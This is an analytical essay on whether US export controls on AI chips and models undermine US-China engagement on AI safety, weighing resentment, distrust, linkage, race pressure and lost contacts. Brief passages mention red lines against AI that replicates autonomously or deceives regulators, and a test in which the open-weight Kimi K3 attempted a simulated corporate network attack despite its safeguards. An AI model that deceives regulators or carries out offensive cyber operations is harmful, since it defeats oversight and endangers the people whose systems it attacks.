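# Whether restricting a rival's AI capabilities undermines international engagement on AI safety

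## What containment and safety engagement consist of

The United States is trying to slow China's AI industry by restricting its access to the chips, machinery and computing power that advanced AI requires. It also wants Chinese developers and officials to handle the technology carefully by testing models for dangerous abilities before release, giving warning when something goes wrong, and perhaps accepting limits that would bind both countries. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether the restrictions undermine these requests.

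The US announced both policies within one week of November 2026. On the 10th, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and China would use a new dialogue to share methods of testing models and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' report *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Five days later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, released a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the American chips they aren't allowed to buy. Bessent's own department, the Treasury, wrote the rule with the National Security Council, according to BIS (2026).

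In this debate, containment means measures intended to slow or limit a rival state's AI capabilities. Engagement means contact intended to improve safety on both sides, such as scientific exchange, incident warnings and formal agreements. Each term covers several different activities, so an argument that holds for one may not hold for another.

### Why computing power matters

A developer trains an AI model by running enormous amounts of data through it and gradually adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Each adjustment is simple arithmetic, but there are so many that only thousands of specialised chips working in parallel can make them in a reasonable time. A developer with more chips can train a larger model, use more data, or try more ideas before settling on one.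 Developers also need chips after training, because every answer the model gives takes computing power.

*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the cost of keeping up with the leading developers multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year, and that the United States and China together hold about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems, the most capable current models. Methods and code cross borders easily through published papers and the engineers who know them. Advanced chips are physical goods made in a small number of factories, so governments can count and stop them. The Washington think tank FDD (2025), which supports the controls, calls computing power China's binding constraint. It cites Chinese founders who name export controls as the main limit on their growth, ahead of money or engineers. Founders have their own reasons to blame Washington for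 delays, but their complaint is consistent with the economics of frontier development.

### Five kinds of restriction

Most containment takes the form of export controls, which require government permission to send listed goods, software or services abroad. The best-known controls cover AI chips. In October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued rules that cut Chinese firms off from high-end chips such as Nvidia's A100, and it has changed which chips are restricted several times since. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Re-Balancing the Strategy of Tech Containment* (2024) describes the rules as covering chips that involve American design, manufacturing equipment, components or workers. The rules therefore also apply to manufacturers outside the United States.

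The same package also covered chipmaking tools, because a country that cannot buy advanced chips can try to make them. It restricted American citizens and companies from directly or indirectly supporting advanced chip production in China. The Institute points out that this affects the servicing and repair of equipment, so a Chinese factory that bought its machines lawfully can lose the people who maintain them.

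The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports by buyer rather than by product. Exporters need a licence to supply any foreign organisation on the list, and the department usually refuses to grant one. In January 2025, BIS added Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer of language models, saying that its research helped modernise China's military.

A Chinese company could get round all of these by renting time on American chips in a third country, without a single chip entering China. FDD traces the flagship models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek to chips bought before the controls or rented abroad. BIS says its rule of November 2026 is meant to prevent companies from circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send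 advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold, while leading developers train on tens of thousands. Data centres that pool their resources over a network count as one.

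Companies as well as governments have also restricted access to finished models. In September 2025 the American developer Anthropic barred firms from using its models if they are more than half owned by companies from countries it does not serve, including China, wherever those firms operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives two main reasons: Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, and customers could use Anthropic's models to improve their own through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

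A government can also order a company to cut off access to its models. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to withhold its two most advanced models from all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to switch both models off for all customers to comply. The Commerce Department withdrew the order later that month, after Anthropic had added safeguards, as the Washington Examiner reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The order is a poor example of containment because it applied equally to allies and China, but it established that the government can use export law to restrict models as well as hardware.

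Sources differ on how broad the purpose of the restrictions is. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes the traditional purpose of export controls as keeping adversaries from acquiring technology that could strengthen their armed forces. The Biden administration called its approach "small yard, high fence", promising strict limits on a few technologies and ordinary trade in the rest. Morrison Foerster describes a wider effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier models with both military and civilian uses. FDD says the aim was to "slow, shrink, and degrade" Chinese progress at the frontier without erasing it. A Chinese official who thinks the purpose is military can treat the controls as a defence matter and discuss safety separately, but one who thinks it is wider has grounds to suspect that a request for slower and more careful releases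 is another attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

China also restricts exports. It responded to American tariffs by putting controls on rare earths, metals that electronics and weapons makers need, as Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. Two Chinese ministries have also proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to the country's control list. They say this is partly for safety, because AI technology could escape control or spread improperly, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

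### Four levels of engagement

The US government has a practical reason to care how Chinese developers behave. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone may download, run and modify its trained parameters, and any dangerous flaw it has would be in every copy. Woodward and Rogoyski describe tests of it by Britain's AI Security Institute and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which, like BIS, is part of the Commerce Department. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about twenty hours, in one of ten attempts. The strongest American models, with their safeguards switched off for the test, completed it in six or seven. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations.

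Sharing information is the least demanding form of engagement. Much of it happens in Track II meetings, where scientists, former officials and other experts talk without speaking for their governments; official talks between governments are called Track I. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a Track II series, produced a statement in Beijing that named "red lines" for AI systems, including replicating autonomously and deceiving regulators. American and Chinese institutions have common ground for such talks. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) compared 44 policy and company documents from the two countries and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk it tracked except privacy. These documents record what institutions profess, which may differ from what their engineers do. Containment threatens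 such exchanges mostly in marginal ways, by making participants wary of what they say and to whom.

Adopting safety practices is a separate matter. A safety practice is a step a developer or regulator takes to reduce danger from AI, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. A state may want such practices for purely selfish reasons, since criminals could use a model to help attack its own power grid. Zhipu AI signed the safety commitments that companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, although, as Siddiqui and colleagues note, China's government did not join the summit's intergovernmental statement. Eight months later, BIS put Zhipu on the Entity List. Self-interested reasons for adopting safety practices can remain after such a listing, but it may reduce willingness to take advice from the country that imposed it.

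Engagement can also be difficult for the American side, because sharing some safety knowledge works against containment. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that sharing the "seatbelts and brakes" of AI could help Chinese organisations develop AI faster. It cites the precedent of American policymakers who hesitated to give Pakistan locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because they feared that a Pakistan more confident of its control would keep its weapons at higher readiness. RAND adds that some techniques would make AI systems more efficient without making them safer, which would help the very developers that export controls have left short of chips.

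Warning each other of AI incidents requires governments. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to establish a channel for such warnings. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the talks on the American proposal left out chip controls. This is an example of separation, which means keeping two issues apart by agenda, staff or institution so that a dispute over one does not stop work on the other. Using an incident channel is harder than taking part in a seminar, because the side that had the accident must admit it and so reveal to a rival something about what its models can do. A government that expects such an admission to lead to new restrictions has a reason not to report the accident, even when the channel is open and staffed.

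Accepting mutual limits is the most demanding level of engagement. The existing example is the understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi that AI should not control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both sides probably gave up little, since neither had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine. With a cap on training powerful models, each side would give up a great deal and would want proof that the other was complying. To a state with fewer chips, a cap may look like containment by treaty, but it may also look like the best offer available if that state expects to fall further behind anyway. Linkage, which makes progress on one issue depend on concessions on another, is hard to avoid at this level because a treaty would limit the same computing power that export controls withhold.

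### Three questions that need separate answers

Critics and defenders of the controls often fail to address each other's arguments because they are answering different questions. One question is whether containment makes China less willing to talk. The evidence on this includes which meetings took place, which ones a government cancelled, and what reason it gave.

Whether containment reduces the adoption of safety practices is a separate question, and the evidence for it is what developers and regulators do. The number of meetings is weak evidence, because a government might break off official talks in anger while its laboratories keep testing models for their own reasons, or it might attend every session and change nothing at home.

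Someone can accept that the controls have reduced cooperation somewhat and still support them, if they think containment gains more than it loses. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, an essay written in reply to the researcher Zilan Qian, takes this position. It concedes that containment hampers engagement in some ways, but ranks containment with slightly hindered engagement first, containment alone second and engagement alone third. The ranking rests on an analogy with nuclear weapons, where stopping their spread while cooperating on reactor safety and waste seems better than doing only one of the two. It is a judgement unsupported by measurement, and it depends on how dangerous one thinks Chinese frontier models are. The essay's writer is unsure about this, since current models seem to them well below the threshold of danger. The essay suggests that Washington could stop selling chips to China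 while giving Chinese companies broad, monitored access to rented computing power. The rule of November 2026 went in the opposite direction. The balance of gains and losses can therefore differ between kinds of restriction, and a single verdict on the controls may hide that.

There are three positions on whether containment undermines safety engagement. The first is that it does, because a state under pressure has little reason to trust safety advice from the state applying it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, for instance, says that the contest over AI has impeded progress towards an international safety framework. The second is that the two can coexist if separate institutions handle them, with government departments imposing restrictions while independent organisations such as METR, an American evaluator of AI models, and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, carry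 out the engagement. The third is that pressure makes a safety agreement more likely, because a country that expects to lose the AI race has more reason to agree to end it. This argument holds only if the controls are strong enough to change Beijing's expectations, and Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that hardware restrictions alone can prevent China from developing advanced AI further.

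## The case that restrictions make a rival refuse safety advice

From the start, some people worried that chip controls would make Washington lose its influence over Chinese AI. A week after the October 2022 rules came out, poppinfresh (2022), in *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, asked how much they would hamper cooperation on climate change, pandemics and other shared dangers. Readers of the post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, replied with more specific fears. One expected China to become less dependent on American chips, which would leave the United States unable to use them to press for safety standards. Another, Geoffrey Miller, thought Beijing would conclude that Washington saw itself in an AI arms race, and would invest more in response.

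Critics have since turned these worries into a general argument. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* describes the argument in order to answer it. Withholding chips antagonises China and so makes it less willing to adopt American safety practices, because nobody takes health advice from "the person who just stabbed you in the chest". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a more sober version of the claim in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He welcomes Anthropic's stated wish to engage China on safety, but expects tighter chip controls to undermine cooperation, and asks supporters of the controls to admit this drawback even if they think the controls are justified. The essay in The Cairo Review blames American policy for blocking an international safety framework, and argues that guardrails cannot gain global acceptance unless China's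 government and companies help to write them.

These critics agree on the conclusion, but they rely on at least five different mechanisms. Each would produce different evidence, and a policy change that removed one could leave the others in place.

| Mechanism | How a restriction would harm safety | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Resentment | Chinese leaders withdraw cooperation in retaliation | Refusals and cancellations soon after new restrictions, whatever the subject of the talks, and a recovery when Washington eases them |
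| Distrust | Chinese officials and developers suspect that American safety proposals are meant to hold China back | Rejection of limits and inspections that Americans propose, alongside acceptance of similar ideas from Chinese or neutral sources |
| Linkage | Beijing uses safety talks to seek relief from the restrictions | Delegations that raise chips in safety meetings, and agreements that wait for an American concession |
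| Race pressure | Developers that are behind save time and computing power by cutting safety work | Less testing and hastier releases as the controls bite, above all at the firms shortest of chips |
| Lost contacts | Chinese engineers no longer meet the people from whom they would learn safety practices | Fewer joint meetings, and slow adoption of practices that are hard to learn from published papers, even where goodwill remains |

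The evidence is strongest for distrust, though mainly as an obstacle to limits and inspections. Governments do tie safety talks to other disputes, and contacts are lost, but these problems affect fewer activities than critics suggest. Resentment explains the tone of Chinese statements better than it explains Chinese conduct. The evidence on race pressure is too ambiguous to support firm conclusions.

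### Resentment

Chinese officials are angry about the restrictions, but their statements also call for dialogue. In October 2026 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using AI products from Chinese companies. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security to suppress Chinese firms and demanded that it revoke the measures. In the same statement, the ministry said it hoped the United States would "make good use of" the two countries' AI dialogue. The ministry responded to the November rule on rented computing power by threatening countermeasures and calling for differences to be resolved through consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

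China had two good occasions to punish Washington by refusing to discuss safety, and both times it asked for more talks. These public statements are limited evidence, because a ministry can call for dialogue while officials elsewhere delay it, and the commerce ministry does not set China's AI safety policy. Still, they count against the simplest version of the resentment argument, under which China would have refused.

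The anger of Chinese commentators is harder to dismiss, since they have no diplomatic reason to moderate it. On 14 May 2026, during President Trump's visit to Beijing, Anthropic published a paper urging Washington to tighten chip controls. Liang and Hu (2026), in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, an article for the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, complained that the company had advocated containment rather than dialogue. Anthropic had earlier accused Chinese developers of copying its models by distillation. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* reports that many Chinese outlets answered that Anthropic had itself trained on internet data taken without permission. Yet the two presidents agreed to open an intergovernmental AI dialogue during the same visit, so resentment of an American company evidently did not stop Beijing from making an agreement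 with the American government.

Some critics argue that Beijing is angry because it has reason to treat the controls as a hostile act. Governments commonly refuse to sell each other fighter jets, they say, but usually reserve embargoes on goods with broad civilian uses for pariah states. These critics see AI chips as goods of the second kind, like steel or oil. Defenders reply that states often restrict technology with both civilian and military uses, such as satellite components and nuclear equipment, without treating the buyer as a pariah.

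Defenders also respond that most of the diplomatic damage has already been done. The United States imposed the controls in 2022, tightened them in 2023 and 2024, and loosened some of them in late 2025. In their view, Beijing would still resent the controls if Washington lifted them tomorrow, so easing them would give up an advantage and earn little goodwill.

This is a reasonable argument against expecting much from a reversal, but trust can recover in part. When Trump partly reversed the tariffs of April 2025, markets regained some of their losses, although investors had just learned how quickly policy could change. A country may likewise prefer a rival that withdraws a hostile measure to one that keeps it, even if it would rather the measure had never existed. The argument also assumes a fixed set of controls, but Washington keeps adding to them. Beijing could not have accounted for the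 rule on rented computing power before it existed. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, concludes from this that governments should avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, does not make repeal of the existing controls a condition for talks.

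Most importantly, a rival that has grown used to the restrictions may be less angry about them, but the other problems remain. Its negotiators can still ask for relief from a four-year-old rule, and an engineer whose employer is on the Entity List faces the same obstacles in the fourth year as in the first.

### Distrust of the adviser

Chinese commentators most often make a different argument, that "safety" is a means of containment. On 30 August 2026 Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, published a long post attacking Anthropic as having become synonymous with surveillance and hegemony. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Beijing often uses the account to signal official thinking. The post described American proposals for "control" of AI as an attempt to make China accept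 "an order partly defined by American companies".

The fullest statement of the argument is Chen (2026), *AI巨头喊“刹车”,小心被算计* ("When AI giants shout 'brake', beware of being outwitted"), a Global Times commentary. Chen compares Anthropic's June 2026 call for leading developers to slow down or pause together to carbon quotas. In Chen's account, rich countries industrialised first, passed their peak emissions, and then proposed a worldwide cap in the name of humanity, overlooking their own past emissions and making latecomers pay for future ones. Chen argues that a global brake on AI would likewise fix today's gap in place, through ceilings on model capability and thresholds for training compute, so that latecomers would have to buy the leaders' products instead of catching up.

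Chen's logic is sound up to a point, whatever one makes of the history. The same limit affects a leader and a follower differently, and a follower that the leader is already restricting has more reason to suspect that the difference is deliberate. But Chen also regards self-improving AI as speculation and calls the fear of human extinction absurd. Someone who doesn't believe in a danger will reject burdensome precautions against it, whoever recommends them, so export controls don't fully explain Chen's conclusion.

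The same caution applies to Chinese suspicion of Anthropic. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company called for a pause three days after filing confidentially to go public, and links its safety message to commercial and geopolitical interests. But many of the critics the analysis quotes are American. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of using talk of risk to suppress cheaper open-source rivals, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called its approach "fear-based marketing". Neither man had been denied chips, so this suspicion can arise without restrictions.

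Export controls give a rival a more specific reason to distrust safety advice, because some of the same people and organisations promote both. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* describes American researchers who present their work on export controls to Chinese colleagues and assume that the colleagues will approve. The Americans reason that everyone wants to avoid catastrophe, that the spread of advanced AI makes catastrophe more likely, and that export controls slow the spread, so everyone should support the controls. According to the essay, they forget that people who agree that fewer actors should have the technology may still disagree about which ones. A Chinese researcher who hears "AI safety" used in this way has reason to ask what else the term includes.

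Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written in May 2026 by a participant in Track II meetings, describes how such suspicion affects particular proposals. Some Chinese experts fear that joint testing could become a way to gather intelligence on Chinese companies. Verifying what a model can do may require access to its parameters, training data and code, and Beijing would probably see that as crossing a red line. A promise without inspection avoids that problem, but neither side could check it. Many Chinese observers also doubt that American commitments last. They worry that Congress or a later president could abandon an agreement and then use China's concessions as evidence against Beijing.

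The distrust is selective, as the mechanism predicts. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says in AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* that China would not accept compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". But Cai supports exchanging information on incident reports, methods of evaluating models and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. An American official could partly meet the objection to one-sided rules, without changing any export rule, by offering China the same information that the US asks China to provide.

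Evidence from ordinary readers also suggests that distrust has limits. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026) examined 61 mainland Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays on advanced AI. In 85 per cent of them, the writer took no position on the essay. One of the four essays was by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a prominent advocate of chip controls. A WeChat account with millions of followers called him "gentle and elegant", and articles about his essay probably reached more than a million readers.

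But a neutral summary isn't an endorsement, and many of these readers saw an edited text. Only 18 per cent of the articles on Amodei's essay mentioned US-China competition. A financial news provider translated nearly all of the essay but left out the paragraph that named the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. Western safety ideas therefore seem to spread readily in China once editors remove references to the rivalry, roughly as one would expect if the rivalry caused the distrust.

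The main objection to the distrust argument is that a state will adopt practices that serve its own interest, whoever recommends them. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* calls it condescending to suppose that Chinese companies cannot act without Western help, and notes that some of their founders take very powerful AI seriously. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment expects "self-interest" to drive safety decisions on both sides. Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua, told Pekingnology that China is now among the leaders in AI and so has a responsibility to explore the way forward. Chinese regulators already require developers to pass tests covering 31 listed risks before offering a generative AI service, according to Lawfare.

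This objection holds for dangers that Beijing already recognises and would itself suffer. It is weaker for other dangers, partly because the two countries do not always mean the same thing by safety. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cautions against the growing Western belief that Chinese views are converging with those of American researchers. Geopolitechs reports the same gap from inside Track II meetings, where Americans focus on catastrophic risks and loss of control, while Chinese participants focus mainly on existing problems such as content rules, copyright and the chip restrictions themselves. Foreign advice would add most on dangers that Chinese regulators do not yet treat as their own concern, where self-interest cannot replace trust in the adviser.

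Self-interest is also a weaker guide where most of the harm falls on other countries, or where a precaution, such as a cap on training, makes sense only if the rival takes it too.

### Linkage

Export controls give Beijing a reason to use safety talks to ask for their removal. Beijing need not be angry or suspicious to do this, because a competent negotiator who rarely meets the other side will use the occasion to raise the largest grievance. When the two governments held their first AI talks in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts, while China sent foreign policy experts "motivated to lift export controls", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). If a government expects to argue about trade restrictions, it sends diplomats, and the two sides' engineers do not meet. Bloomberg found a similar problem before the talks planned for 2026, when Chinese officials were still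 asking about the agenda, partly to decide whom to send.

The Carnegie Endowment responds that Washington should reject any exchange of "chips for safety", as it did in 2024. Thorbecke agrees that governments should not trade chip access for promises about dangers that cross borders. Both positions may be wise, but they cover only what the United States will concede. China can keep raising the subject as long as the controls exist, and each time it does, the two sides have less time to discuss anything else.

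Not everything Beijing wants is tied to the restrictions, however. According to the Yuyuan Tantian post, its terms in August 2026 were that Washington must show that American AI companies face the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits before any "substantive" discussion. The post also wanted all participants to decide together where genuine security threats end and technological competition begins. That second demand bears on export controls, since Washington justifies them by national security, but neither demand is for access to chips. The commerce ministry's October statement likewise called for an end to the restrictions and for better use of the dialogue, without making one a condition of the other.

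Linkage can delay official talks and lower their technical quality, but it has little direct effect on what happens inside Chinese laboratories. Anyone who argues that the disappointing meeting in Geneva led to careless practice in Beijing or Hangzhou therefore needs to explain how.

### Race pressure

The remaining argument about incentives is that a country that has fallen behind will skimp on safety. Testing takes time, staff and computing power, and a developer short of chips may prefer to use all three to make its model more capable. Governments are similarly tempted to avoid rules that would slow their own industry. The essay in The Cairo Review emphasizes a belief common in Washington that the first country to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work, will gain a decisive advantage. If both governments come to believe this, neither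 will want to discuss slowing down, and export controls strengthen the belief by showing how highly the United States values the lead. The essay quotes a 2017 warning by Amodei himself that a race between the two countries could become "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

Anthropic now draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same premise. Its *2028* (2026) argues that a neck-and-neck race is the dangerous case, because companies on both sides feel pressure to release models without prudent testing and governments hesitate to regulate. It proposes tighter controls to secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. A leader with that margin could be more cautious, and the company expects engagement with China on safety to go best when the American advantage is large.

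This argument has some merit. A developer can delay a release by three months and stay well ahead if its nearest rival is two years behind, but not if the rival is three weeks behind. But the argument is about how cautious the leader can be, while the question here is how the follower behaves. A wide gap might persuade Chinese developers that racing is pointless, or it might persuade them to skip every precaution they can, and the argument doesn't show which is more likely.

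The leader must also use its lead to be cautious, and so far that lead has been small. Geopolitechs cites estimates from the spring of 2026 that put Chinese models seven or eight months behind. Fudan University pointedly notes that Anthropic called for a collective slowdown on 4 June 2026 and released two new frontier models on 9 June. Anthropic did not break a promise, since it had said that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less, but the episode shows how hard it is for a leader to slow down while others are close. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes the related objection that governments that give up safety oversight to stay ahead accept permanent risks in return for temporary benefits.

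Theory doesn't decide the matter either. In ChinAI, Ding doubts that a large American lead is safer and cites a well-known model of AI races by Armstrong and colleagues. According to the quoted passage, when teams keep their progress private, adding more teams makes the outcome worse at low levels of capability but better at high ones. The result is a reason not to assume that fewer competitors always means more safety, but it concerns the number of teams and has little direct bearing on how far ahead the leader should be.

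Chinese developers' safety disclosures are consistent with race pressure but don't establish it. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. Thorbecke cites a later count by Concordia AI, in which 5 of 10 leading developers had reported results alongside at least one release in the past year. The samples differ, so the two figures do not show a trend. From June 2025 to April 2026, the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 per cent, which counts against the view that the controls have displaced safety work.

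Chinese companies also race against one another, as American ones do, and would continue to do so if Washington lifted every restriction. To measure the effect of the restrictions fairly, researchers could check whether the Chinese firms shortest of chips do less safety testing than better-supplied ones. Until someone makes that comparison, race pressure is a plausible harm of the restrictions, but nobody knows how large it is.

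### Lost contacts

Restrictions can also interrupt the spread of safety practices without changing anyone's opinions. A published paper can explain what a safety test measures, but people who run these tests also learn a good deal by comparing methods and failures with each other. The essay in The Cairo Review reports that American blacklisting has made it harder for several leading Chinese AI organisations to take part in international conferences. It also reports that no leading Chinese AI company attended a 2025 meeting in Singapore on priorities for safety research, although Chinese academics and safety researchers did. The essay does not establish that the blacklists kept the companies away.

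Scientists face a less formal obstacle. Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities to interact directly. She wants them to be able to join technical discussions without fearing that doing so will make later travel or academic exchange harder. If that fear is common, a government can reduce contact without banning any meeting, because cautious researchers will choose not to attend.

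Yet contact has survived four years of controls. *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026), published four months earlier by the same scholar, described Track II dialogues that had continued quietly on loss of control, cyberattacks and biological risks. Thorbecke counts a dozen such discussions between Chinese and Western groups since 2023. The two accounts are compatible if experts already in these networks still meet while newcomers and company engineers find it harder to join.

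Export controls are only one cause of the losses. The United States left China out of a 2024 meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco, according to Geopolitechs, though no export rule required it to. Alibaba banned its staff from using Anthropic's Claude after a government vulnerability database reported a backdoor in it, according to Xiao. She suggests that researchers use online platforms or meet in third countries. Washington could support either option without selling chips to China.

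## The case that restriction and engagement can run through separate institutions

Many defenders of the controls accept that restrictions cause friction with China. They propose to keep that friction out of safety work by assigning restriction and engagement to different people, or at least by discussing them in different meetings. Washington could then continue withholding chips and still hope to influence Chinese safety practice.

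*Export Controls Are AI Safety* argues that what matters most is who does the talking. Its writer works on export controls and hopes that colleagues who work on engagement succeed. The essay concedes that Chinese researchers may never believe the writer means well, but says they can still build relationships with organisations that have nothing to do with the controls. It also says that some engagement on safety frameworks, in which developers set out how they will test for dangerous abilities and respond to them, succeeded while the controls were in force, but it gives no examples, which weakens this evidence. The institutions that work on restriction and engagement also overlap more than the essay suggests. It presents RAND as an institution that works on restriction, but RAND also publishes advice on engaging China.

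In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) makes an argument for "AI safety in parallel" that relies less on goodwill. Each country reduces the dangers of its own AI because it believes its own security requires this, whatever the other does. The most important decisions happen inside each country. Talks still help, because each side can get better at finding and fixing dangers and learn what precautions the other takes. Leaders who know nothing about a rival's precautions will assume there are none, and may race harder.

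None of this requires trust. An American official cannot simply take a Chinese counterpart's word that China tests for a certain danger, but can often tell from detailed discussion whether the Chinese side has thought seriously about the problem. Sheehan regards that as useful evidence of what China might do.

Sheehan also has a reason beyond diplomatic convenience for keeping chips out of the talks. Nobody yet knows how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful, so progress depends on a long effort by people who want to solve the problem. A government that makes the effort only to get better chips will make it half-heartedly. If that is right, trading chips for safety would be a bad deal even for an American government that was happy to sell the chips. However, the argument covers only precautions that a country would take alone. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and accepts that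 safety in parallel may not be enough.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, propose that technical experts from both governments meet regularly to compare how they assess and reduce a short list of risks. The list might include AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks or make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable output, such as defective code, that could cause a disaster in critical infrastructure. Export controls, China's policy of releasing open-weight models, and Chinese access to leading American models would stay off the agenda. Neither side would offer concessions. MacCarthy and Schonander model this approach on the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, in which, on their reading, Biden and Xi negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

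These exclusions would stop China from using the talks to ask for chips, and the United States from using them to make Chinese models less capable. MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see any pressure to abandon open-weight models as a disguised attempt to hold back its industry. Their proposal would still let experts work together on making such models more secure, an unsolved problem because users can modify a downloaded model without its developer's knowledge. Before the September talks, Bessent said he expected them to cover both open- and closed-weight models, according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*. That would fit the proposal if the Americans asked how to secure open-weight models, but not if they asked China to stop releasing them.

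### Who restricts and who engages

In practice, few of the organisations involved handle only restriction or only engagement. Most of the role descriptions below come from Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which surveys the agencies in both capitals.

| Organisation | Role in restriction or competition | Role in safety work |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | |
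| BIS (Commerce Department) | Runs export controls and the Entity List | Its control lists limit what researchers may share |
| CAISI (Commerce Department) | Assesses the capabilities of Chinese models | Has the government's largest group of experts on testing frontier models |
| Treasury | Helped write the November 2026 rule on rented computing power | Leads the AI talks with China |
| State Department | Promotes a secure supply chain for American data centres | Helped lead the 2024 talks; its arms control bureau works on the risk of escalation |
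| AI laboratories | Some refuse to serve Chinese-owned companies | Know most about how frontier models behave; let CAISI test them voluntarily |
| Universities and independent evaluators | Must check foreign partners against sanctions lists | Do joint research and attend Track II meetings |
| **China** | | |
| Ministry of Commerce | Uses export controls and other trade measures | Takes part in the AI talks |
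| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Promotes Chinese proposals for global AI governance | Led the Chinese delegation in 2024 |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Funds research and innovation | Has sent a vice minister to international safety meetings |
| Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator | Controls online information | Registers generative AI services and requires security assessments |
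| Research institutes | Some develop models; one is on the Entity List | Several test models and study frontier risks |

The American government has separated the two policies more by agenda than by institution. The September talks left out chip controls, but the Americans who led them, Bessent and US trade representative Jamieson Greer, also negotiate with China on trade. An administration official told Curi and Caputo that the two men were "the point guys on China", which suggests that they got the job because they handle China, not because anyone wanted to keep safety separate from trade.

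China has done much the same. Its commerce ministry announced that the first AI dialogue of 2026 took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The ministry that objects most vocally to American restrictions therefore also takes part in the safety talks.

### What separation requires

The ways restrictions can harm engagement suggest what separating the two would require. Officials who handle both subjects, or discuss them in one meeting, can easily trade one for the other, so each subject should have its own staff and agenda. Each side also needs a counterpart with similar knowledge and authority, because engineers learn little from diplomats. The talks must avoid topics that would help the rival build more capable AI, or the officials in charge of restrictions will have good reason to stop the exchange.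 The rival also has to accept the separation, since one government cannot keep a subject out of a meeting if the other insists on raising it.

CAISI shows how hard it is to find separate staff. Any serious discussion of testing would need its experts, but they work in the same department as BIS, and they also assess Chinese models. The Asia Society thinks these assessments make CAISI a politically awkward diplomatic partner, because American debates over Chinese companies sometimes politicise its findings. A Chinese engineer who explains a model's weaknesses to CAISI might reasonably wonder where the information will go. Washington could reduce that worry by barring CAISI from sharing with BIS what it learns in the talks, though China would have no way to check that CAISI complied.

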